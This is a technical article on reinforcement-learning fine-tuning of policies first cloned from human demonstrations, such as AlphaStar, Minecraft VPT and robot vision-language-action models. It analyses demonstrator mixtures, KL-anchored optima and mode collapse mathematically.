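# From Many Demonstrators to One Agent: Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Cloned Control Policies

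## Copying people first, then training for reward

Reward fine-tuning of a cloned policy is a two-stage method for training programs that play games or control robots. In the first stage, a neural network learns to predict what people did at each moment in recordings of them playing the game or steering the robot. In the second stage, the same network acts on its own, and training makes behaviour that earned a high score more likely. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the two kinds of feedback behind these stages. An expert can demonstrate a task, or can reward and penalise someone else's attempts at it.

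Three families of system supply most of the evidence on what the second stage does to the first.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent of the rankings. It was then trained with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, plus extra reward in some games for following a strategy taken from a human game.

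*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy to copy the players in about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web. The videos don't record key presses or mouse movements, so a second network inferred them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the policy for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, a tool that usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes to obtain.

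Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They learn by copying demonstrations pooled from many laboratories. *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts 22 datasets from 21 institutions in one such pool, Open X-Embodiment. Engineers who then train a VLA with reinforcement learning commonly reward the finished task. For example, the reward might be 1 if a cup ends up on the right shelf and 0 otherwise.

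### Predicting what people did

A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action in view of the observations so far. The usual notation is

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

the probability of action $a_t$ at step $t$, where $s_t$ stands for every observation and action since the episode began, and $\theta$ for the weights of the network, the numbers that training adjusts. In StarCraft the possible actions at one step number about $10^{26}$, so AlphaStar's network assembles each action from parts (what to do, with which units, where), but the output is still a probability for each.

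Running a policy through one episode produces a trajectory, the whole sequence of observations and actions:

$$\tau = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_T, a_T).$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor. Some factors describe the world, giving the probability of each new observation after the last action. The others are the policy's action probabilities $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, and only these depend on $\theta$.

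Behavioural cloning fits the policy to recordings of people by making the following loss as small as possible, summed over all the recordings:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t^{\text{human}} \mid s_t).$$

At each recorded moment, the network assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and the loss increases by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the person took. With base-2 logarithms, an action given a probability of one half adds 1 to the loss, and an action given one in a hundred adds 6.6. When people act differently in the same situation, the loss is lowest if the probabilities match how often people take each action. For example, if 70 demonstrators in 100 lift a cup by the handle and 30 by the rim, the best prediction is 0.7 for the handle and 0.3 for the rim. The network produced by this stage is the base policy.

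That formula has no term for winning, so a blunder in the recordings counts as much as a brilliant move. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) state explicitly that the theory's "expert" may be any policy, good or bad. The learner never observes a reward and can only aim to do about as well as the people it copies.

### Learning from reward

A reward is a number, $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$, that arrives after an action. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards:

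$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

For AlphaStar's main reward every term is zero except the last. Reinforcement learning looks for weights that make the expected return $J(\theta)$ as large as possible, meaning the average of $G$ over the trajectories that the policy itself produces. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to move the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\, G(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big].$$

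The derivation uses the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The logarithm turns the product of probabilities for a trajectory into a sum. The terms for the environment's dynamics do not contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero. Engineers therefore do not need a model of how the game or the physics works. They let the policy act, record the return, and adjust the weights.

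In the simple explanation in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a positive return makes a trajectory more likely and a negative return makes it less likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this basic form credits every action in a trajectory in proportion to the same return. A bad move in a won game therefore becomes more probable along with the good ones, and only averaging over many games separates them. AlphaStar and VPT both use refined versions that score actions relative to an estimate of the return already expected.

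The policy gradient formula closely resembles the one for cloning, which raises the log-probability of actions that people took, giving each a weight of one. The policy gradient raises or lowers the log-probability of actions that the policy itself took, weighting each by the return. The second stage can therefore reinforce only behaviour that the policy already produces now and then.

### Measuring variety and change

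Two quantities from information theory describe what happens to a policy between the stages. Entropy measures how spread out its choices are:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log_2 \pi(a).$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference policy $\pi_0$, here the base policy:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log_2 \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

Suppose a robot's base policy lifts a cup by the handle half the time and by the rim half the time. Its entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. After reward fine-tuning it uses the handle with probability 0.9 and the rim with probability 0.1. The entropy has fallen to

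$$0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 = 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

and the divergence from the base policy is

$$0.9 \log_2 \tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2 \tfrac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.763 - 0.232 = 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

A policy can change a great deal without its entropy falling. If further training reversed the probabilities, to 0.1 for the handle and 0.9 for the rim, the entropy would still be 0.47 bits, but the divergence between the two fine-tuned policies would be 2.5 bits. The divergence also depends on the order of the two policies in the formula. A robot that now always takes the handle has a divergence of only 1 bit from the fifty-fifty base policy, but the divergence computed the other way round is infinite, because the base policy sometimes takes the rim and the new policy never does.

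Entropy at a single step is also a poor guide to how much whole trajectories vary. A robot might choose with equal probability to lift a cup by its handle or its rim, then make a thousand movements with no randomness. Its entropy averages about a thousandth of a bit per step, even though it has two very different ways of lifting the cup.

In the second stage, both AlphaStar and VPT use a KL anchor, a penalty that grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from the base policy's.

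### Why engineers use both stages

A cloned policy learns from situations that people reached, but its own actions can lead it into situations they never demonstrated. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, after which the camera shows a scene that no demonstration contained and the next movement is more likely to be wrong as well. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. In the version stated in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations its demonstrator met can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own. This is because each of the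 $T$ steps carries a chance $\varepsilon$ of a first slip, and in the worst case every step after the slip goes wrong too. With one error in 10,000 steps and a task of 1,000 steps, the bound allows 100 mistakes per attempt, compared with an expected 0.1 if errors were independent.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy was to let the learner act, ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reached, and add the answers to the training data. This requires an expert who is available to answer, so it doesn't work with demonstrations from a million StarCraft replays or a collection of web videos, where the people recorded can't be asked.

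Researchers disagree about how badly errors compound in practice. Foster and colleagues attribute part of the quadratic growth to an analysis that only counts mismatched actions. For cloning with the logarithmic loss above, they prove that the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the network can represent the expert. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not hurt performance. But in their theory, the quadratic growth can return when reward accumulates over the whole episode and the expert does not always act the same way in the same situation. A crowd of demonstrators, treated as one expert, certainly varies in this way.

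Cloning errors may be worse in robots. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct control tasks in which the imitator's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system damps out disturbances. Their result applies to simple imitators, whose movements are a smooth function of the current state with at most a fixed amount of noise. Policies that commit to several movements at a time can avoid this exponential growth, and so can imitators whose demonstrations were sufficiently spread out. The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not contradict the walking robot results of Foster and colleagues, but it does give robot builders a reason to distrust cloning on its own. That reason mostly does not apply to game-playing agents.

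Even a perfect copy would only match the skill of its demonstrators. AlphaStar's cloned agents were competent but fell well short of that. Its developers finished the cloning stage on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200, but the agents averaged only about 3,700 on the public ladder.

Why not skip the people, then, and train for reward from the start? The trouble is the first success. To collect one log in Minecraft, a player who already faces a tree must hold down the attack button for about three seconds, which at 20 actions per second makes 60 consecutive attack actions. If an untrained policy attacks with probability one half at each step, as Baker and colleagues assume for illustration, its chance of managing this in one attempt is

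$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 9 \times 10^{-19}.$$

The average wait for such an unbroken run would be about 3.7 billion years of continuous play. Until then the return is zero, which makes the policy gradient zero, so the policy learns nothing from its failures. A policy that has learned from people to attack trees, and does so with probability 0.9 at each step, succeeds about once in 560 attempts, which is often enough for it to learn from the reward. When Baker and colleagues tried reinforcement learning from a random start, the policy occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves but never learned to gather logs reliably.

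In StarCraft, discovering new strategies is harder than finding reward, since every decisive game has a winner. Vinyals and colleagues describe a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft and handles them clumsily, it loses more often, so training pushes it back toward ground units. The chance that it will find the thousands of correct steps needed to make an air force effective is negligible. Human games already contain both strategies, so starting from them gives the second stage several workable ways of playing to improve, where random exploration might have found only one.

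The reasons for combining the stages are therefore mostly practical, and we can infer little from them about the character of the resulting policy. Its behaviour came from many people with different habits and aims, and was then reshaped by a single measure of success. It is unclear whether fine-tuning keeps the demonstrators' different ways of acting or favours one until the others vanish. It is also unclear whether the policy acquires a stable goal, meaning an outcome that it keeps bringing about when its circumstances, starting point or usual route change, or only becomes more reliable at routines that used to end in reward. And since AlphaStar can take a strategy as an instruction and a VLA takes a written command, it is an open question whether the trained network is one agent or a set of skills from which the instruction selects.

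## A cloned policy as a mixture of its demonstrators

Behavioural cloning fits one network to recordings of many people. With unlimited recordings and a flexible enough network, each whole episode would become as likely under the base policy as it is in the data. The base policy would then be a mixture of its demonstrators:

$$P(\tau) = \sum_d p(d)\, P_d(\tau).$$

Here $p(d)$ is the share of recorded episodes from demonstrator $d$, and $P_d(\tau)$ is the probability that $d$ produces the trajectory $\tau$. An episode from this mixture looks as if someone had picked a demonstrator at random and let that person play to the end. The label $d$ can also stand for a person following a particular plan, since the same player may open one game with aircraft and the next with ground units. The formula describes behaviour and does not imply that the network stores a separate copy of each person.

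### How past actions identify a demonstrator

A network trained in this way never picks a demonstrator. It only gives probabilities for the next action. For whole episodes to come out as the mixture requires, those probabilities have to depend on what has happened so far:

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_d p(d \mid s_t)\, \pi_d(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad p(d \mid s_t) \propto p(d) \prod_{i<t} \pi_d(a_i \mid s_i).$$

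The second formula is Bayes' rule. It raises the weight of every demonstrator who would probably have taken the actions in the episode so far. The observation probabilities cancel out as long as the game responds to the same actions in the same way whoever is playing.

Suppose half of a set of StarCraft recordings come from Ann and half from Ben. Ann chooses an aircraft in 90 per cent of her production decisions and Ben in 20 per cent of his, and both choose a ground unit otherwise. If the cloned policy begins with aircraft, its probabilities change as follows.

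| Aircraft built so far, with no ground units | Probability that the player is Ann | Probability that the next unit is an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The odds on the first choice were nearly even. That choice then serves as evidence of which demonstrator the policy is imitating, and after three aircraft the policy plays almost exactly like Ann. It opens with ten aircraft in a row in 17 per cent of its games. If it ignored its earlier choices and kept choosing aircraft with a probability of 0.55, it would do so in only 0.25 per cent.

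There is some evidence that real networks make this kind of inference. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) examined a network trained to predict the next character in records of chess games. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity, separated players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 much better than a probe on an untrained network did. In the final layers, the estimate of skill influenced which move the network chose. If a cloned policy works this way, a blunder that loses a piece also makes further weak moves more probable, because it is evidence of a weak player.

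### Mixing, averaging and switching

Suppose that half the demonstrators steer a robot to the left of an obstacle and half steer it to the right. A policy that mixes the demonstrators goes left in about half of its episodes and right in the others, and it finishes the route it began. A policy that averages them heads for the middle and hits the obstacle. A policy that switches between them starts to the left, turns back toward the right, and may turn again. Only mixing satisfies the formula above. Averaging produces a movement that no demonstrator made, and switching combines demonstrated movements into a sequence that nobody would have followed.

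Whether a cloned policy averages its demonstrators depends mainly on the form of the network's output. If the network outputs a single movement and learns by minimising squared error, its best output is the mean of the demonstrations. *Energy-Score Stabilized Attentive Mixture-Density Policy* (Fujita, Ichiwara and colleagues, 2026) points out that this mean can send a robot arm straight at an obstacle. A Gaussian output adds a spread around the mean but still has only one peak. If the demonstrators steer by −1 or +1 equally often, the best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its most probable movement is 0, which no demonstrator made, and 38 per cent of its movements fall within half a unit of 0. Training on reward can have the same effect. In *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a Gaussian policy hardly moved in a task with goals placed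 symmetrically around the start, because the pulls towards opposite goals cancelled.

An output distribution with more than one peak can avoid this. A network with discrete tokens divides each range of movement into bins and gives every bin its own probability, so it can put half the probability on the left, half on the right and none in between. The width of the bins limits how precise the movements can be. If the policy chooses the movement of each arm joint independently, it may also combine one person's shoulder movement with another's elbow movement. Predicting the tokens in sequence, each conditioned on the earlier ones, removes that risk. A mixture of Gaussians also has several peaks, each with its own weight.

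Diffusion policies start from random noise and remove it in steps until a short sequence of movements remains. Different noise should lead to different movements, so engineers expected these policies to preserve every demonstrated mode. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block through half a turn, either clockwise or anticlockwise. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image, so that each training batch contained both directions equally. In all ten training runs, the policy still collapsed towards one direction, which differed from run to run. On average, 97.6 per cent of a policy's attempts went in that direction.

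The researchers trace the collapse to the learned network rather than the diffusion method itself, because a denoiser computed exactly from the demonstrations produced both directions about equally often. Standard training pairs each demonstration with noise at random, so a heavily noised clockwise push looks much like a heavily noised anticlockwise one, and the best prediction for both is their average. As the noise decreases, the network has to separate the two directions again. The trained networks responded to the difference only 5.6 per cent as strongly as the exact denoiser, so a slight bias toward one side could decide nearly all of a policy's attempts. When the researchers matched each demonstration with nearby noise instead, the rarer direction became 6 to 15 times as common across three simulated two-way tasks. They did not test flow-matching policies, which also turn noise into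 movements. Because a robot policy may have lost most of its variety before it receives any reward, researchers need to measure the base policy before attributing narrowing to the reward.

Switching depends mainly on memory. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) gives the formula for a clone that sees only the current state $x$:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_d p(d \mid x)\, \pi_d(a \mid x).$$

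This policy in effect picks a new demonstrator at every step. If nothing in the current state reflects earlier production, a clone of Ann and Ben builds an aircraft with probability 0.55 at every production decision. A clone that conditions only on its last decision alternates between runs of aircraft, averaging 4.4 units, and runs of ground units, averaging 3.6. Both clones build an army that is 55 per cent aircraft, which neither Ann nor Ben would normally field.

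However, a policy can often stay on one route without memory, because the current state shows which route it has taken. Only demonstrators who went left have been level with the left side of the obstacle, so even a memoryless clone that gets there continues on the left. It is likely to waver only near the fork, and a policy that commits to several movements at a time has fewer chances to do so. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) treats this link between state and action as a defect. The demonstrator's identity influenced both the earlier actions that led to the present state and the action taken now, so the clone learns a correlation that the state alone does not cause. The paper proposes weighting the data with a learned model of how actions change the world. That makes sense if the purpose is to learn what each situation calls for by itself, but when a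 policy is meant to reproduce several complete ways of acting, the correlation keeps it on one route.

VPT's memory covers only about six seconds of Minecraft, so the policy has to rely on what is on the screen to continue a long project. An explicit instruction, such as AlphaStar's strategy statistic $z$ or a VLA's written command, makes switching less likely because it is present at every step.

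### When a policy's own actions mislead it

So far the hidden variable has been the demonstrator's habits. Demonstrators also know things that the recordings leave out, and this makes the same inference go wrong. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert's choices and their results, without being told where the prize is, correctly learns that opening a box is always followed by a prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it can only pick a box at random, but it still predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The paper calls this a self-delusion, and later work calls it an auto-suggestive delusion.

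The error lies in which evidence counts. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. For an expert's action, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta \mid a, o) \propto p(\theta)\, p(a \mid \theta)\, p(o \mid \theta, a).$$

If the model chose the action without knowing $\theta$, the factor $p(a \mid \theta)$ has to go, because the choice carries no information about the hidden fact. Writing $\mathrm{do}(a)$ for an action that the model chose itself, the correct version is

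$$p(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto p(\theta)\, p(o \mid \theta, a).$$

Ortega and colleagues show the consequences in a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. This failure should divide the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by three. But an imitator that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one. The odds therefore double after a failure. If all five arms seemed equally likely to be the best at first, the probability for arm 3 rises from 20 to 33 per cent. In one of three sample runs of 20 rounds, the imitator pulled a wrong arm 19 times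 and won five payouts. In another it mostly pulled a different wrong arm, and in the third it found the right one. With the corrected formula, the imitator settled mainly on the best arm in all three runs.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran the same kind of game for 2,000 rounds in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. Where cloning failed, the imitator kept repeating its first, random choice and did no better than chance. A small change in the reliability of the expert or the payouts could determine whether cloning failed. Cloning worked over a wider range of conditions when the expert made more mistakes, which fits the arithmetic above, since a less reliable expert's choice is weaker evidence. Self-driving car researchers have reported similar repetition in steering and braking.

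A policy should sometimes treat its own past actions as evidence of which demonstrator it is imitating. If Ann and Ben differ only in taste, there is no hidden fact for the policy to get wrong. Treating its first aircraft as evidence of Ann commits it to playing like Ann, as the mixture requires. With the corrected formula, it would stay at even odds between Ann and Ben and switch between them throughout the game. Delusion occurs when the demonstrator's choice also depended on a hidden fact about the world. For example, a Minecraft player may dig at a certain spot because she saw iron there a minute earlier. A policy that copies the digging has not seen any iron, but it may later act as if it had.

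Ortega and colleagues, like Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, propose that an expert advise the model while it acts in training. In their account, learning the corrected behaviour from recordings alone remained an open problem, because recordings do not show what would have followed the model's own choices. They expect the problem to be negligible where the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

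Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested whether a model can lose the delusion by training on its own attempts. Their game is a padlock with 15 two-position levers. The first ten settings in the code are the same in every game and the last five are random. The simulated experts knew the full code and never needed more than 15 moves. A small transformer learned to predict their moves and the signal that the lock had opened. The researchers then let it play, labelled its attempts as successes or failures, and trained it further on them. They measured delusion as the KL divergence between the model's predictions that the lock was open and the true probabilities.

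| Model | Delusion measure | Attempts that opened the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Then trained on its own attempts | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

Training the model on its own output reduced the delusion measure almost eightfold but hardly changed how often the model succeeded. The model had learned that its attempts often fail, which is different from learning to search for the code. A player who sets the ten known levers and then flips the other five one after another tries 6 of the 32 possible codes, and so opens the lock 18.75 per cent of the time. Both versions of the model did slightly worse. The experiment supports the claim that training a cloned model on its own results corrects its false inferences, but it gives little reason to think that this correction alone makes the model much more capable.

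### Planning for a weaker player's next move

Douglas and colleagues describe a related failure, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the hidden variable is the skill of whoever will act next. It arises when engineers ask a cloned model for the actions of people who went on to win. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. If the demonstrators play at random, they win with three diamonds in one game in eight and after an opening heart in one game in four. Two thirds of the winners therefore began with a heart, and a model that imitates winners opens with a heart equally often. Yet if this model opened with a diamond, it would play the other two and always win. It usually avoids this better opening because most of the demonstrators who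 chose it played a heart later and lost.

The researchers trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. When asked for winning play, it scored 0.71 moving first against a random opponent, counting a draw as half a win. After two rounds of further training on its own games, it scored 0.83. Over those two rounds, the measured gap between its ordinary predictions and its predictions for winners fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The theory guarantees only that the gap closes in the limit, so the experiment shows that play improved but not that greater coherence caused the improvement.

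### Whether a base policy has a goal of its own

The cloning loss has no term for winning, and a base policy cloned from demonstrators with different aims largely lacks a goal. Within an episode it can act toward one demonstrator's goal, sometimes with skill, but it doesn't keep bringing about any single outcome when its circumstances change. For example, some Minecraft players build houses and others look for diamonds. A clone that has laid a floor will probably add walls, because its actions so far resemble a builder's. If someone moves it to a cave, it may start mining, because its situation now looks more like a miner's.

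The claim is harder to defend when all the demonstrators want the same thing. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) models such demonstrators as imperfect versions of one optimal policy, with expertise ranging from near 0 (acting almost at random) to 1 (following that policy). Under this model, the mixture contains many kinds of error but only one aim, so removing the errors should leave a policy that pursues that aim.

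Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this in chess by training networks to predict moves in online games, using only players below a maximum rating. They prove that, if all players are equally represented in every position, a perfect clone that samples from its predictions cannot beat the best of them, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. But the clone can beat them all if it samples at low temperature, which means almost always choosing the most probable move. This works like a majority vote, because different players make different blunders while many find the same good move. Networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 in this way. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, probably because stronger players vary less in their moves, leaving fewer individual errors for the vote to remove.

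These networks won more effectively than anyone they had copied, without any training on reward. It is reasonable to say that their behavior was partly directed at their demonstrators' shared goal. But a vote also preserves mistakes that most demonstrators share. If most players fall for the same trap, low temperature makes the clone fall for it more reliably. The vote removes minority styles along with minority errors. A robot that lifts a cup by the handle with probability 0.7 and by the rim with probability 0.3 would almost always take the handle at low temperature, even if both grips worked equally well. The clone can also still switch between plans that serve the same goal. An air attack and a ground attack might each win, while alternating between them loses.

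Filtering the recordings to winners, as AlphaStar's developers did in the last part of cloning, also weakens the claim, because the choice of data then depends on who won, even though the training loss does not. In the card game, random players win three games in eight, and a clone of the winners wins two in three. If the clone then repeatedly plays many games and learns only from those it won, its success rate rises to three in four, then five in six, then nine in ten. Douglas and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to an optimal policy when the reward is a simple success or failure at the end and the base policy gives every action some probability.

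A policy that learns from its own wins in this way is doing a form of reinforcement learning. With a return of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the policy gradient raises the log-probability of the actions in won games and ignores the rest, as cloning the winners does. Filtering human games once is a much weaker version, because it keeps the blunders of players who won by luck. In the card game, two thirds of the winners had chosen the worse opening. How strongly a base policy pursues a goal therefore depends on how its developers selected the recordings, as well as on the training loss.

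## How reward changes the mixture

Reward fine-tuning starts from the mixture of demonstrators and makes rewarded trajectories more probable. If training includes a KL anchor, a short formula gives the best policy training could reach and each demonstrator's share in it. Without an anchor, training can settle on one way of acting even when others would earn just as much reward.

### The best policy under a KL anchor

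Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory under the base policy and $Q(\tau)$ its probability after fine-tuning. Anchored training looks for the $Q$ that maximises

$$J(Q) = \sum_\tau Q(\tau)\, G(\tau) - \beta\, D(Q \,\|\, P).$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the base policy. With $\beta = 0.25$, each unit of divergence subtracts a quarter of a point of reward. The divergence uses natural logarithms, so one unit equals 1.44 bits.

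To find the maximum, define a target distribution that multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the return:

$$P^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P(\tau)\, e^{G(\tau)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, e^{G(\tau)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $G(\tau) = \beta \ln \frac{P^*(\tau)}{P(\tau)} + \beta \ln Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

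$$J(Q) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(Q \,\|\, P^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $Q$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $Q = P^*$, so the best $Q$ is $P^*$.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for whole trajectories. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same formula with calculus and shows that there is only one optimum. The result requires a reward with an upper limit and assigns zero probability to anything the base policy would never do. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

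### New weights for the demonstrators

The base policy is a mixture, $P(\tau) = \sum_d p(d)\, P_d(\tau)$. Substituting this into the optimum gives another mixture of the same demonstrators:

$$P^*(\tau) = \sum_d p^*(d)\, P^*_d(\tau), \qquad p^*(d) = \frac{p(d)\, w_d}{Z}, \qquad P^*_d(\tau) = \frac{P_d(\tau)\, e^{G(\tau)/\beta}}{w_d}.$$

Here $w_d$ is the average of $e^{G(\tau)/\beta}$ over demonstrator $d$'s trajectories. A demonstrator whose trajectories earn more reward gets a larger share of the mixture, and within each share the higher-reward trajectories become more common.

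Suppose half of a set of Minecraft recordings come from builders, 30 per cent from explorers and 20 per cent from miners. An episode earns a reward of 1 if the player obtains a diamond and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 0.25$, a failed episode has a weight of 1 and a successful one has a weight of $e^4 = 54.6$. Miners succeed in 20 per cent of their episodes, so their average weight is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 54.6 = 11.72$.

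| | Builders | Explorers | Miners | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share before training | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Success rate before training | 1% | 2% | 20% | 5.1% |
| Average of $e^{G/\beta}$ | 1.54 | 2.07 | 11.72 | 3.73 |
| Share at the optimum | 20.6% | 16.6% | 62.8% | 100% |
| Success rate at the optimum | 35.5% | 52.7% | 93.2% | 74.6% |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the successful episodes far outweigh the failures. Each demonstrator's share becomes proportional to the number of successes that demonstrator contributed, which gives about 10 per cent for the builders, 12 per cent for the explorers and 78 per cent for the miners. The policy then always succeeds, and it acts as the base policy did in the 5.1 per cent of episodes that ended with a diamond, so all three groups remain in the mixture. At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy is already very close to this limit, with a success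 rate of 99.9 per cent.

Successful miners were eight times as common as successful builders in the base policy, and they remain so in the optimum at every value of $\beta$. Because the reward is the same for every diamond, the proportions among the episodes that found one do not change.

### Actions can change but luck cannot

Training optimises only the policy's choices, not the world's responses to them, as described in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025). For example, a Minecraft policy can learn to dig more often in promising places without changing the probability that ore is there. The derivation ignores this limit and assumes that training can freely set the probability of each trajectory.

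When chance matters, the optimum takes a different form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the policy's expected reward after action $a$, minus the penalty for its later departures from the base policy. The calculation averages over the world's possible responses before taking the exponential. The trajectory formula takes the exponential first, so it gives too much weight to gambles that happened to turn out well.

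In the card game of Douglas and colleagues, three diamonds always win, but an opening heart wins only half the time. With random play as the base policy and $\beta = 0.25$, the trajectory formula would have the policy open with a heart in 66 per cent of games, but the best policy that a player could follow opens with a diamond in 66 per cent.

Chance also changes what happens as $\beta$ approaches zero. Suppose that success in the Minecraft example depended entirely on hidden ore, and that the three groups differed from their first move. At $\beta = 0.25$ the shares would be about 40, 25 and 34 per cent, and the success rate would rise only from 5.1 to 7.8 per cent. As $\beta$ fell further, the miners' share would approach 100 per cent, because mining has the best odds and the policy could improve its success rate only by mining more often. All three groups therefore keep a share at small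 $\beta$ only if the policy can learn which of each group's actions lead to diamonds.

### Training without an anchor

Without an anchor, the objective is the expected return alone. Korbak and colleagues point out that if one output has a higher reward than any other, the best policy produces only that output. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, every way of dividing all the probability among them gives the same expected return, and the training process determines whether the policy keeps producing more than one of them.

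Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analysed this process in a slot-machine problem with $K$ good arms that each pay 1 and one bad arm that pays 0. The policy has one adjustable number $\theta_i$ per arm and picks arm $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. They studied REINFORCE, which is the basic policy gradient applied after every attempt, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes several attempts at once and scores each against the group's average. They proved that for both methods, without an anchor and with small enough steps, the probability of picking one particular good arm approaches 1.

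The mechanism is easiest to see in GRPO. Suppose a group of ten attempts contains eight successes, six from arm A and two from arm B. Every success receives the same credit, so training reinforces A three times as strongly as B. The next group will probably contain more attempts from A. A group in which every attempt succeeds produces no update, so the process slows as failures become rare.

REINFORCE has the same bias while failures remain. Once they are gone, the policy changes only by chance. If two good arms each have a probability of 50 per cent and the step size is 0.1, one pull of A raises its probability to 52.5 per cent. The policy then picks A more often, but each pull of A raises A's logit by less than a pull of B would lower it, so the two effects cancel on average. The random steps become small only when one arm has nearly all the probability, so the policy tends to stay there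 for a long time.

The published proof for REINFORCE reaches a stronger conclusion, but it requires the odds against the leading arm to fall on average at every step. This does not always hold. With no failures left and the policy choosing arm A 60 per cent of the time, the odds against A rise from 0.667 to an average of 0.670 after one update. A weaker conclusion holds in this simple case. The policy spends a growing share of its time close to a single arm, but a long run of luck can still replace that arm with another.

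The theorem also rests on assumptions that do not fit a game-playing agent or a robot. It assumes that the policy makes one choice per episode and that adjusting one arm's number does not directly change the others. In a neural network the actions share weights, so practising one way of grasping a cup may improve or worsen another. The theorem also assumes that the good arms are exactly equal, which real strategies rarely are. Finally, the result concerns endless training and does not show how long a collapse would take.

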